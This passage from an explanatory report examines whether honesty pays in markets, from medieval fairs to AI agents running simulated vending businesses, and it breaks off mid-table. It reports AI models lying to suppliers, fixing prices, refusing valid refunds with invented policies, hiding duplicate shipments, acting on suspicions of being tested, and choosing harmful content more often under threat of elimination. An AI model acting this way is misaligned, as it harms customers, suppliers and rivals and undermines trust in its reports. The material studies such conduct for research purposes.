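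The system can work at any discount factor above about 0.57, even though no two traders in this model ever meet twice. If the same two traders kept meeting and always noticed cheating, the threshold would be only slightly lower, at 0.5. The system can also work when cheating is much more tempting. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating earns seven times as much as honest trade and half of any damages are lost in payment, but a discount factor of 0.9 is enough.

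The judge must be honest or at least have a reason to act honestly. A judge who demands money from honest traders by threatening them with a false record may lose their fees if they stop using him. Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be harder to stop him from taking bribes to hide a cheat's record, since both he and the cheat would gain. A rating platform paid by the sellers it rates has a similar conflict of interest. The record must also stay with the trader, because a trader who could take on a new identity would escape any unpaid judgment.

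The real fairs depended less on voluntary payment than the model does. Public courts enforced contracts there, according to *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012). By the 1260s, the fair-wardens appointed by the counts of Champagne could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Town and church courts also heard merchants' cases. The fairs are therefore poor evidence that reputation alone can support trade between strangers, although the model shows that it could.

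The counts also used exclusion to protect merchants beyond their borders. In 1242–43, people from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs. The count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims received compensation.

In the model, calculating and moral traders both earn 2.5 a round, so the judge protects a moral agent from cheats without giving it an advantage over a far-sighted profit-maximiser.

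### What competition rewards

Competition can hurt a moral seller when cheating lowers costs and customers do not mind. Suppose the kitchen reseller makes $8 on each oven, and a rival saves $10 an oven by dumping its scrap in the river. If the rival cuts its price by $10, the reseller must either lose customers or match the price and lose $2 on every sale.

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that competition spreads misconduct that people often blame on greed, such as child labour, bribery and misleading accounts. He assumes that business owners value ethical conduct but will pay less for it when they are poorer. Misconduct by one firm lowers its costs and then the market price, which reduces its rivals' incomes and makes them less willing to pay for ethical conduct. An agent with fixed moral rules would keep following them as its income fell, so it would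 be more likely to go out of business.

Some bribes spread easily because both sides gain. If an importer pays a customs officer to reduce a tariff, both end up with more money, so neither has any reason to report the bribe. If senior officials then sell customs posts to the highest bidder, honest candidates cannot afford them.

Shleifer doubts that customers will stop such practices, since most of them want cheaper shoes and do not care who makes them. He is more hopeful about the long run because competition makes societies richer, and wealthier societies spend more on ethical goods and law enforcement. Even if he is right, honest firms may close before that happens.

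A firm can earn more by behaving ethically if enough of its customers care. Davies's *Abstinence from Child Labor and Profit Seeking* models two firms competing on price for customers who place different values on goods made without child labour. If only one firm uses child labour, both make larger profits than they would if they sold the same product.

Customers can also want a seller to be dishonest. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State. Stations could not compete on the price of a test, but they could attract customers by passing cars that should have failed, for example by testing a low-emission car in place of the customer's. A grateful driver might then spend thousands of dollars on later repairs at the station. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York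 had estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed.

Bennett and colleagues found that car-testing stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, was associated with more lenient testing. New stations, which had few regular customers, responded to competition by being the most lenient, while stations whose customers were less likely to leave responded less.

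The researchers could not see which passes were fraudulent, so they inferred leniency from pass rates. But differences between the cars were unlikely to explain the pattern, and competition had a larger effect where results were easier to manipulate. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of carmakers that also linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions.

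In vehicle emissions testing, inspectors can earn a good reputation among customers by illegally passing cars that should fail. An AI inspector that always reported the true result would lose drivers with dirty cars to a more lenient rival, and the people who breathe the exhaust fumes have no say in which inspector those drivers choose.

Competition can also lead firms to treat people better. Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, studied 34 large cuts in US import tariffs, which exposed American manufacturers to more foreign competition. She compared 254 affected firms with 254 similar firms in other industries. In the three years after a cut, the affected firms added about 0.3 to 0.4 more socially responsible practices than the comparison firms, an increase of roughly 18 to 23 per cent on their starting average of 1.75.

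Most of the improvement benefited employees and customers. Practices that helped the environment increased much less, and those that helped society at large hardly changed. This fits the evidence from share prices that firms lose more by harming people they do business with than by harming outsiders. Flammer's measure counts good practices but does not subtract bad ones, so a firm could have improved its score while doing more harm. Her study also does not show directly that the new practices increased profits.

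### Morals in laboratory markets

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested whether trading changes what people are willing to do. They offered participants €10 to let the experimenters kill a healthy young mouse. Of those who decided alone, 46 per cent accepted. In another version, a buyer and a seller could share €20 if they agreed on a price for the mouse's death, and 72 per cent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less.

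Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2023) reproduced this pattern in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* but explained it differently. In the original experiment, people who decided alone made one choice, while the traders had several rounds. The three researchers separated the effects of trading and repetition in a new experiment, and attributed the decline in moral behaviour to repetition.

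Some buyers will pay to avoid causing harm. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao (2015) let sellers choose between a cheap product that harmed a third person and a more expensive one that did not. In Switzerland, many buyers paid extra for the harmless product, and sellers kept offering it even when they faced more competition. Harmful production was more common in the same market in China, although participants in the two countries had shown similar concern for others when they made choices outside the market. In both countries, buyers cared less about the harm than people did when making a similar choice alone.

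The premium shows that a harmless seller can find customers, but the harmless product also costs more to make, so its seller may not earn more than a harmful one.

Christoph Huber and colleagues (2023) ran a much broader test in *Competition and Moral Behavior*. They asked independent research teams to design experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then randomly assigned 18,123 people to 45 of the designs. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Results varied between designs more than chance would explain, so no single experiment, including the one with the mice, should be given much weight.

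These experiments test whether people's morals weaken under competition. An AI agent's rules might not weaken, but its owner could still replace it with a less scrupulous agent.

### Rich societies and honest people

Trust seems to be good for whole economies. Surveys of trust do not go back far enough to compare countries across the twentieth century, so in *Inherited Trust and Growth* (2010), Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc estimated past trust from the attitudes of Americans descended from immigrants. People whose ancestors left a country at different times inherited different levels of trust, which indicated how trust had changed there. Incomes grew more in countries where inherited trust had risen more, even after allowing for permanent differences between countries.

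Jeffrey Butler, Paola Giuliano and Luigi Guiso (2016) found in *The Right Amount of Trust* that income was highest among Europeans with an intermediate level of trust. They suggest that people who trust too little miss good deals, while those who trust too much are easier to cheat. This result is about trusting others, not about being honest.

Even if honesty makes a society richer, its honest members don't necessarily earn more than its cheats. Suppose residents of two towns meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma once with each partner. Honest residents always cooperate and the others always cheat.

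| | Honest residents earn | Cheats earn | Town average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town with 90 per cent honest residents | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Town with 10 per cent honest residents | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The more honest town is more than twice as rich as the other, and its honest residents earn more than the other town's cheats. But within each town, cheats earn more than honest residents, so an honest resident could gain by starting to cheat. If people copied their most successful neighbours, the richer town would gradually lose its advantage.

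The comparison between towns measures how much people gain from living among honest neighbours. A cheat living among them gains too, unless they can recognise it and refuse to deal with it. Competition between towns could favour honesty if honest towns grew faster than cheating spread within them, but they would need some way to keep cheats from moving in.

The owner of a market has a reason to keep cheats out, because it earns money from everyone's trade. The counts of Champagne took large revenues from their fairs, paid for courts and negotiated safe passage for visiting merchants. A platform that charges commission on each sale has a similar interest in honest trade, although it also earns commission on dishonest sales that nobody discovers.

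## What happened when AI agents ran businesses

The evidence from merchants, companies and laboratory markets is about people, and AI agents may behave differently when they run a business. The longest record of their behaviour comes from simulations by Andon Labs, which tests AI models in realistic business operations. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes the first, in which an agent ran a vending machine and could lose track of the business. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine and gave up after about 18 simulated days. It announced by email that the business was closing, then complained about "Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination".

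The best models now keep the machine running for a full year, so researchers can study how they treat suppliers, customers and rivals.

### The rules of the simulation

In *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, orders goods by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. It also pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if the agent misses this fee for more than ten days in a row.

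Some suppliers try to exploit the agent by quoting absurd prices or switching the goods after agreeing a deal. Honest suppliers still bargain hard, deliveries can be late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. Customers can write at any time to demand a refund.

In the multi-player version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but each has its own score.

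Each score is an average over a few runs, usually five. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. The best model so far has made about a quarter of that, so differences in business skill could easily hide any effect of honesty.

### Whether anyone remembers being cheated

Honesty can be profitable in the simulation only if those an agent cheats treat it differently afterwards, and customers apparently do not. According to Andon Labs, sales depend on factors such as the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that one of the tested models, Claude Fable 5.2, already had information about the simulation. The model described each product as having a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity,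 which measures how strongly sales react to price. In the Arena, customers almost always choose the cheapest option.

Refusing a refund would not change any of these factors. The words "such as" leave room for others, but Andon Labs' description includes no way for a cheated customer to stay away or warn other people.

If customers do forget, they are all like the grinder buyer who was about to move abroad, and only a moral agent has a reason to refund them. In that case, the results cannot show whether customers' trust is worth more than the refunds, because trust has no value in the simulation.

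Suppliers negotiate by email, but the description mentions no way for them to warn each other about a buyer that lies. Rivals in the Arena, however, are AI agents that can discover a broken agreement and retaliate by cutting their prices. They also have a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, according to a model's reasoning quoted in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

The agent also knows when the year will end, and under its instructions unrealised profits will not count. It would therefore have little reason to be honest in the last weeks, even if everyone in the market remembered all its past dealings.

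### The first price-fixers

Claude Opus 4.6, the model that went back on the Snickers refund, finished its simulated year in February 2026 with an average of $8,018. Inc. reports about $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model from Google.

Opus 4.6 got a 40 per cent price cut from one supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer that ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. According to the website Claude World, it had bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier.

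It was no more honest with its rivals in the Arena. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reprints an email the agent sent to Gemini 3 Pro under the name Charlie Downs, proposing that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Futurism reported that the agent also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied it months later. It sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals desperate for stock.

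In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat the next Claude model, Opus 4.7, in the Arena. According to Blockchain News, the claim that it won with cleaner tactics came from a post by OpenAI's chief executive, who had an obvious interest in saying so. But Andon Labs later described GPT-5.5 in similar terms. The prices the model quoted to suppliers were real, and in the June Arena games it never accepted an invitation to fix prices.

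GPT-5.5, the cleaner model, beat Opus 4.7 when they competed but did much worse when each ran a machine alone. Without competitors, Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 and GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524.

One possible reason is that staying out of a cartel can be profitable even for an agent with no morals. Suppose three machines sell 90 bottles of water a day between them, each bottle costs $1 to stock, and customers buy whichever is cheapest. If all three charge $3, each sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $60. If two keep to $3 and the third charges $2.90, the third sells all 90 and makes $171. It earns this whether it refused to join the cartel or joined and then cheated. An honest agent could therefore win in the Arena without anyone rewarding its honesty.

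Cartels also complicate the idea that moral agents cooperate. Cartel members face a prisoner's dilemma, but if they cooperate, customers pay more. A moral agent would not join a cartel, and customers benefit when a less scrupulous member breaks the agreement.

### Better behaved and poorer

Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 in May and found none of the lying and power-seeking it had seen in other recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than earlier models. It earned much less than its predecessors when working alone, and it lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena. At first glance, these results seem to show that acting morally reduces profits.

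Most of its losses were unrelated to honesty. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena it charged far more for a Coke than its competitors and kept the price there even after sales stopped, reasoning that it was a premium seller. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

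Bargaining is the one weakness that might be connected to Opus 4.8's better conduct. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and an agent that invents rival quotes may get better offers. According to a post on Backlist, Anthropic also listed poor robustness against adversarial agents as a weakness in its own report on Opus 4.8. But an honest buyer can still refuse a bad price and look elsewhere.

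Andon Labs then ran the model again with less reasoning before each step, and it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. The company hypothesizes that long reasoning fills up the model's working memory, so it condenses its notes more often and forgets more. At the highest setting, the model used about five times as much reasoning and condensed its notes more than twice as often. Since a technical setting greatly changed one model's earnings, there is reason to be cautious about attributing differences between models to their morals.

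It is also doubtful that Opus 4.8 was a moral agent. When it turned down a dishonest option, it seemed to do so out of fear of the consequences. In one case it decided not to collude because this was "risky and probably against the rules", which is how a far-sighted profit-maximiser would reason if it overestimated its chance of being caught. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reasoned like a moral agent when it decided that "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion".

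### Misconduct that did not pay

The next model, Claude Fable 5, went back to lying to suppliers about lower quotes from competitors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports that the model planned to turn a rival into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

In five Arena games against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished behind both, so it gained little from organising cartels, at least compared with its rivals. Working alone, it also earned much less than Opus 4.7, however much reasoning it used.

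In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This is weak evidence that Fable 5 is more inclined to collude, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, though the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

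Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to induce it. The company speculates that what the model refused to do depended on how easily others could detect it rather than how much harm it would do, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. A quiet agreement on prices is harder to detect than outright fraud. If the company's speculation is right, Fable 5 behaved roughly as theory predicts an unconstrained agent would, cheating when it is unlikely to be caught.

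Opus 5 made more money with similar methods. In July it averaged $11,182 on its own, a record at the time, but its lead over Opus 4.7 was only about $245. That difference could easily be luck, because Andon Labs gives margins of error of about $2,100 and $1,200 for the two averages. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

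Some news reports attributed the $11,182 to a contest between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, but Andon Labs lists it as a solo result. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price in that contest and soon sold below it. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore broke its word, although Andon Labs had not yet seen a GPT model lie to suppliers.

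### An honest leader and a dishonest runner-up

By September, GPT-6 Astra had taken the lead with $15,515, almost 40 per cent more than Opus 5. The gap was well outside the margins Andon Labs gives for the two averages. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says Astra never lied. The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose, so honest mistakes about prices, which are common, do not count.

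Astra's record is the best evidence in these simulations that an agent can earn more than dishonest rivals without lying, but it does not show that honesty caused the higher earnings. The customers forget past dealings, so they could not have rewarded Astra for being honest, and Andon Labs attributes high scores in general to steady work throughout the year and good supplier prices.

The same post describes three newer models, none of which fixed prices. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about 30 times, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. All three newer models deceived suppliers:

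- **Opus 5.5** took the prices it had really paid, cut each by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. It also refused refunds.
- **GPT-6 Sol** lied about a competing supplier's quote, the first time Andon Labs had seen a GPT model lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw.
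- **Grok 4.7** lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, and wrote into its notes a policy of concealing duplicate shipments.

GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone, and it won three of the four Arena games among these models. In those four games, it averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three models engaged in misconduct, so that cannot explain why GPT-6 Sol won.

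| Model | Average balance when working alone | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, ignored refund complaints, fixed prices |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceived others, fixed prices |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
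| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, withheld refunds, fixed prices |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, never accepted price-fixing |

The two models with the cleanest conduct are at the top and bottom of the table. Release date explains much of the ranking. The highest score to date has risen by about $822 a month, which would account for about $5,750 of the $7,500 gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, released seven months apart.

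Owners also care about what an agent costs to run. A simulated year costs $810 in computing with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these costs reduces Astra's lead in earnings from about $1,090 to about $380. An owner could reasonably choose Sol for its lower running costs and end up with the less honest model. Higher earnings may therefore not bring the more honest agent more deployments.

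### An agent that suspected a test

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 repeatedly considered whether someone was testing it during its simulated year. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and a customer's complaint as a possible exam question. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices and paid about 40 per cent more than necessary for its goods. 新智元 puts it in twelfth place with $9,628, compared with $16,484 for the new leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Andon Labs thought that reluctance to take risks explained only part of the poor result.

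An agent that suspects it is in a simulation may behave better than it would in a real business because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it believes there are no real victims. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 considered what punishments the designers might have programmed, which is sensible for a profit-maximiser but has no exact equivalent in real business.

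Anthropic measured this sort of awareness in its related model Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from its behavioural audits, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. Some models in Andon Labs' simulations also recognised the setting as artificial, and there is likewise little or no estimate of how this affected their behaviour.

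### When thinking costs money

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to study misconduct across a wider range of models. They had 20 models, including Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, each run a vending machine for a simulated year. In some experiments the agents worked alone, and in others four of them shared a market. The researchers neither told the agents to break rules nor forbade it.

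The Harvard Gazette describes a broad pattern of misconduct. Agents refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal product variation or citing company policies that did not exist. Three agents formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It collapsed when one member found another selling below the agreed price and called this a "declaration of war". Soltes concluded from the agents' reasoning that the misconduct was deliberate and aimed at profit.

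The study only partly supports the idea of honour as a shortcut. The agents that paid for their own computing did save effort by adopting a simple habit, but the habit was to dismiss most refund requests.

Simple rules are favoured when thinking is expensive, but the most profitable simple rule depends on how much business an agent loses by refusing claims. Suppose that considering a claim costs 20 cents, the average refund is $3, and half the claims are valid. An agent that considers every claim and pays the valid ones spends $1.70 per claim. One that pays every claim spends $3, and one that refuses every claim spends nothing. If each unjust refusal lost $5 of later business, refusing every claim would cost $2.50 per claim, and considering each claim honestly would be the cheapest policy. In a market where customers forget unjust refusals, the agent loses no later business, so refusing every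 claim is cheapest.

Soltes called the agents' behaviour myopic, and in most businesses it would be. In this simulation, however, it may have suited the incentives. The finding is more worrying for real deployments, where an agent might carry the same habit into a market in which customers remember being cheated, and lose money by cheating too much.

### How much the lies were worth

The obvious way to measure the value of misconduct is to run the same model with and without a ban on lying. No published Vending-Bench results do this. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 comes closest, but the models differed in too many other ways for the gap in their earnings to show the effect of honesty alone.

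The financial gain from a few individual acts can be roughly estimated. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" in its review of the year as a strategy that had saved it hundreds of dollars. Even if the savings were $900, they would be about a ninth of its final balance and well below its lead of about $2,500 over Gemini 3 Pro. The claim of hundreds of dollars is the agent's own and counts only what it saved.

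Lies to suppliers may have been worth more. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 a can for soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price. Opus 5.5 then falsely told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price, which saved 35 cents a can.

But the lie was worth that much only if an honest buyer would have got no discount. An honest buyer could have asked the new supplier for $1.00 without claiming to have that price already, or contacted several suppliers and used a real quote. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of the known liars without inventing quotes. The lie's value is the difference between the price it secured and the best price an honest buyer could have got, which could be anything from zero to 35 cents a can. Similarly, Opus 4.6 might have won some or all of its 40 per cent discount without pretending to be loyal.

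Researchers could make better estimates by identifying every lie in a run and tracing what happened next. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* describes a method for identifying the lies. A language model lists each email's checkable claims about the sender's identity, prices, cash balance, stock and past actions, and the researchers compare these with the simulation's records. Claims about cash need special treatment because an agent's balance changes during the day, so a figure that was accurate when sent can look false by evening.

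A direct comparison would be more convincing, but it would take many more runs than Andon Labs normally does. Suppose a ban on lying and withholding refunds would cost an agent $500 a year. Andon Labs gives a margin of about $1,370 for Opus 4.6. If that is the typical spread between single runs, researchers would need about 120 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If it is the uncertainty of the five-run average, they would need about five times as many. The smaller experiment would cost around $25,000 at GPT-6 Sol's computing costs.

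The experiment would also need customers and suppliers that remember how an agent has treated them. Otherwise it would measure what the moral agent gives up but not what others might offer it in return.

### Fifteen real businesses

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, each AI agent thinks up a business, runs it with real customers and tries to earn more than the others. In early December 2026, Andon Labs listed 15 businesses, five each for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all of them had lost money.

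| Maker of the model | Sales, all five businesses | Combined loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11 | $1,013 | $95 and $503 |
| OpenAI | 0 | $447 | $18 and $254 |
| Google | 1 | $1,282 | $130 and $311 |

Same Day Funeral Programs lost the most money, $503, and made two sales. Santa Picked Up and Rescheck Desk made the most sales, four each, but Santa Picked Up lost $177 and Rescheck Desk lost $134.

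OpenAI's models ranked highest by profit alone, although none of their businesses had sold anything. A business called Exhibit Volume had the smallest loss, $18, but no sales. At this stage, an agent could beat its rivals by spending less, so the ranking is a poor guide to which agent would run a better business over several years.

The trial gives agents customers who can remember, complain and post reviews, which the vending machine simulation apparently lacks. But 12 sales across 15 businesses are too few for reputation to have much effect. These agents had trouble finding customers at all, as new firms do whether or not they intend to treat customers honestly.

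## What experiments with AI traders show about morals and earnings

The models in the vending machine simulations differed in skill as well as honesty. Researchers can separate the two by giving one model different aims and comparing what it earns. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, did this with GPT-5.1 in a market for expert services. Customers for expert services, such as car repair or medicine, often cannot tell how much work their problem needed, even afterwards.

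### Experts and their customers

In each market, four AI experts competed for four AI customers. A customer's problem was equally likely to be big or small, and solving it was worth 10 to the customer. Experts had an expensive treatment, which cost them 6 and always worked, and a cheap one, which cost them 2 and solved only small problems. Each expert posted a price for each treatment. Customers then chose an expert, or stayed away and received 1.6. Those who chose an expert had to pay even if the problem remained.

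Experts could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (under-treatment), giving the expensive treatment for a small one (over-treatment), or billing for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one (overcharging). In some markets customers could verify which treatment they had received, so experts couldn't overcharge them. Customers who got the expensive treatment still couldn't tell whether they had needed it.

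The instructions told selfish experts to maximise their own payoff, fair-minded experts to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, and "efficiency-loving" experts to maximise the combined payoff of expert and customer. A control group had no stated aim. All four experts in a market had the same aim.

When experts and customers met only once, and customers had no protection against cheating, almost nobody used an expert unless the experts were efficiency-loving. When the market ran for 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers took part. The table shows an expert's average earnings per round in these longer markets. Each figure comes from 15 markets.

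| Experts' aim | Treatment hidden, experts anonymous | Treatment hidden, experts recognisable | Treatment verifiable, experts anonymous | Treatment verifiable, experts recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 2.04 | 2.17 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Own payoff | 1.31 | 1.57 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Fairness | −0.01 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| Combined payoff | −0.82 | −1.06 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

When the treatment was hidden from customers, selfish experts gave the cheap treatment to every customer with a big problem and earned more than fair-minded experts. Fair-minded experts earned the most when customers could verify the treatment.

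The moral agent's apparent win probably has more to do with prices than with trust. In the anonymous markets with verifiable treatment, customers paid fair-minded experts 5.80 on average and selfish experts 2.67. Erlei and Meub found that customers chose mainly by price and gave little thought to what an expert could gain by cheating. Because all the experts in a market shared the same aim, the fair-minded ones never had to compete with a selfish expert's prices. If a selfish newcomer had charged 4 for the cheap treatment, slightly less than the fair-minded experts' usual price, and given it to all four customers, it would have made 8 in that round, while the fair-minded experts were averaging 0.85.

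Customers did best with efficiency-loving experts, earning about 6 a round when the treatment was hidden. But those experts charged too little to cover their costs, so no owner could afford to run them for long.

### When customers could recognise an expert

In half of the longer markets, customers could recognise each expert from one round to the next. Each customer knew only how an expert had treated them personally, because customers could not share their experiences.

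Being recognisable made some experts slightly more honest. When the treatment was hidden, experts with no stated aim planned under-treatment about 6 percentage points less often and overcharging about 2 points less often. Efficiency-loving experts planned under-treatment about 7 points less often and overcharging about 12 points less often. But they also planned over-treatment about 11 points more often, and fair-minded experts did so about 22 points more often.

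This is probably because customers notice some kinds of cheating more easily than others. They know whether their problem was solved and how much they paid, so an expert they can recognise has reason to avoid leaving problems unsolved or charging a lot. Over-treatment always solves the problem, and the customer never learns that the cheap treatment would have worked. According to Erlei and Meub, fair-minded experts had a further motive to over-treat. Curing a small problem cheaply leaves the customer much better off than the expert, and the expensive treatment narrows this gap, although it wastes 4.

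However, the pattern was not stable. When customers could verify the treatment, fair-minded experts planned over-treatment about 29 points *less* often if they were recognisable. This partly fits the explanation, because customers could now see an unnecessary treatment on the bill. But the same experts also planned more under-treatment, which the explanation does not predict.

Selfish experts planned to under-treat nearly everyone, whether or not customers could recognise them. When they were recognisable and the treatment was hidden, their customers earned an average of 0.87 a round, about half what they would have received by staying away. These customers could remember who had failed them and leave, but they kept coming back because the prices were low.

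Human customers seem to be less forgiving. In an earlier experiment with people and almost the same rules, reputation reduced overcharging from 79 to 62 per cent and under-treatment from 73 to 64 per cent. The AI customers' tolerance may also be specific to GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025. A more capable model might detect its losses and leave.

### A moral and a selfish seller in the same market

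Unlike Erlei and Meub, Lu and colleagues made agents with different aims compete. They trained one version of GPT-4o to maximise its own payoff, and a moral version to give equal weight to its own payoff and to Alger and Weibull's Kantian question ("what if my partner did the same?"). Two agents then sold similar products for 300 rounds, setting a new price each round.

Each unit cost 1 to make. If a seller charged p and its rival charged r, it sold

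100 × e^(8 − 4p) / (e^(8 − 4p) + e^(8 − 4r) + 1)

units. Two competing profit-maximisers would charge 1.47 each, while a cartel would charge about 1.93. The researchers used two sets of instructions, one stressing long-run profit and the other pointing out that a seller can sell more by undercutting its rival. The table gives the profit per round that the formula implies at the average prices of the last 20 rounds.

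| Seller | Rival | Told to protect long-run profit | Told that undercutting sells more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 31.1 | 22.4 |
| Moral | Selfish | 28.5 | 22.7 |
| Selfish | Moral | 30.5 | 23.0 |
| Moral | Moral | 28.6 | 20.7 |

The selfish seller earned more than the moral one whenever the two competed, by 2.0 under the long-run instructions and by 0.3 under the undercutting instructions. Under the long-run instructions, an owner would earn more with a selfish agent, whichever kind the rival used. Under the undercutting instructions, most of the differences are too small to support firm conclusions, because the researchers ran each pairing only a few times.

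The moral seller charged slightly more than its selfish rival, 1.68 compared with 1.66 under the long-run instructions, so it did not lose by being generous to customers. It also tended to keep its price fixed while the rival adjusted. Customers did benefit when both sellers were moral, because the average price was 1.64, compared with 1.73 when both were selfish.

Neither seller could lie about its product or break a promise, so the moral agent could not profit from being trusted. The result fits the theory that concern for customers is not profitable when sellers compete on price.

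### Harmful posts that lost money

In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), the possible victims were outsiders. In each round, an AI agent read about a real viral event, chose a meme about it and posted the meme in an online community. The agent earned points modelled on Reddit votes. Some memes were harmful, for example because they contained slurs or presented false claims about a public figure as fact.

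Ten models played with and without pressure to survive. Under pressure, an agent needed 50,000 points instead of 25,000 and faced elimination if it did too badly. All ten models chose harmful memes more often under this pressure, by 14.8 percentage points on average.

The threat of elimination seems to have mattered more than pressure to earn points. In a follow-up with three of the models, neither telling agents to pursue points aggressively nor setting a higher target increased harmful choices. Adding an elimination rule, even in calm language, raised the rate of harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 per cent, though the size of the increase is uncertain (95 per cent interval, 1 to 17 percentage points). This suggests that an owner who threatens to shut down an unprofitable agent may get worse behaviour than one who only asks it to maximise profit.

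All ten models then competed in a tournament. The top three models chose harmful memes in 22 to 23 per cent of rounds, and the bottom two in 88 and 92 per cent. Sakib and colleagues also calculated that nine of the ten would have finished with more points if each harmful meme had scored as much as that model's average funny one.

The designers' settings made this outcome likely. Let b stand for a meme's basic popularity. A harmless meme in the right community earned 6b. A harmful one had a 30 per cent chance of removal, which cost the agent 4b, so on average it earned

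0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

Harmful memes were slightly more popular to begin with, but not by enough to make up for losing half the reward. The table compares the best harmful and best harmless choices, averaged over 98 events. The figure for no removals follows from the formula.

| Chance that moderators remove a harmful post | Best harmful choice | Best harmless choice |
|---|---|---|
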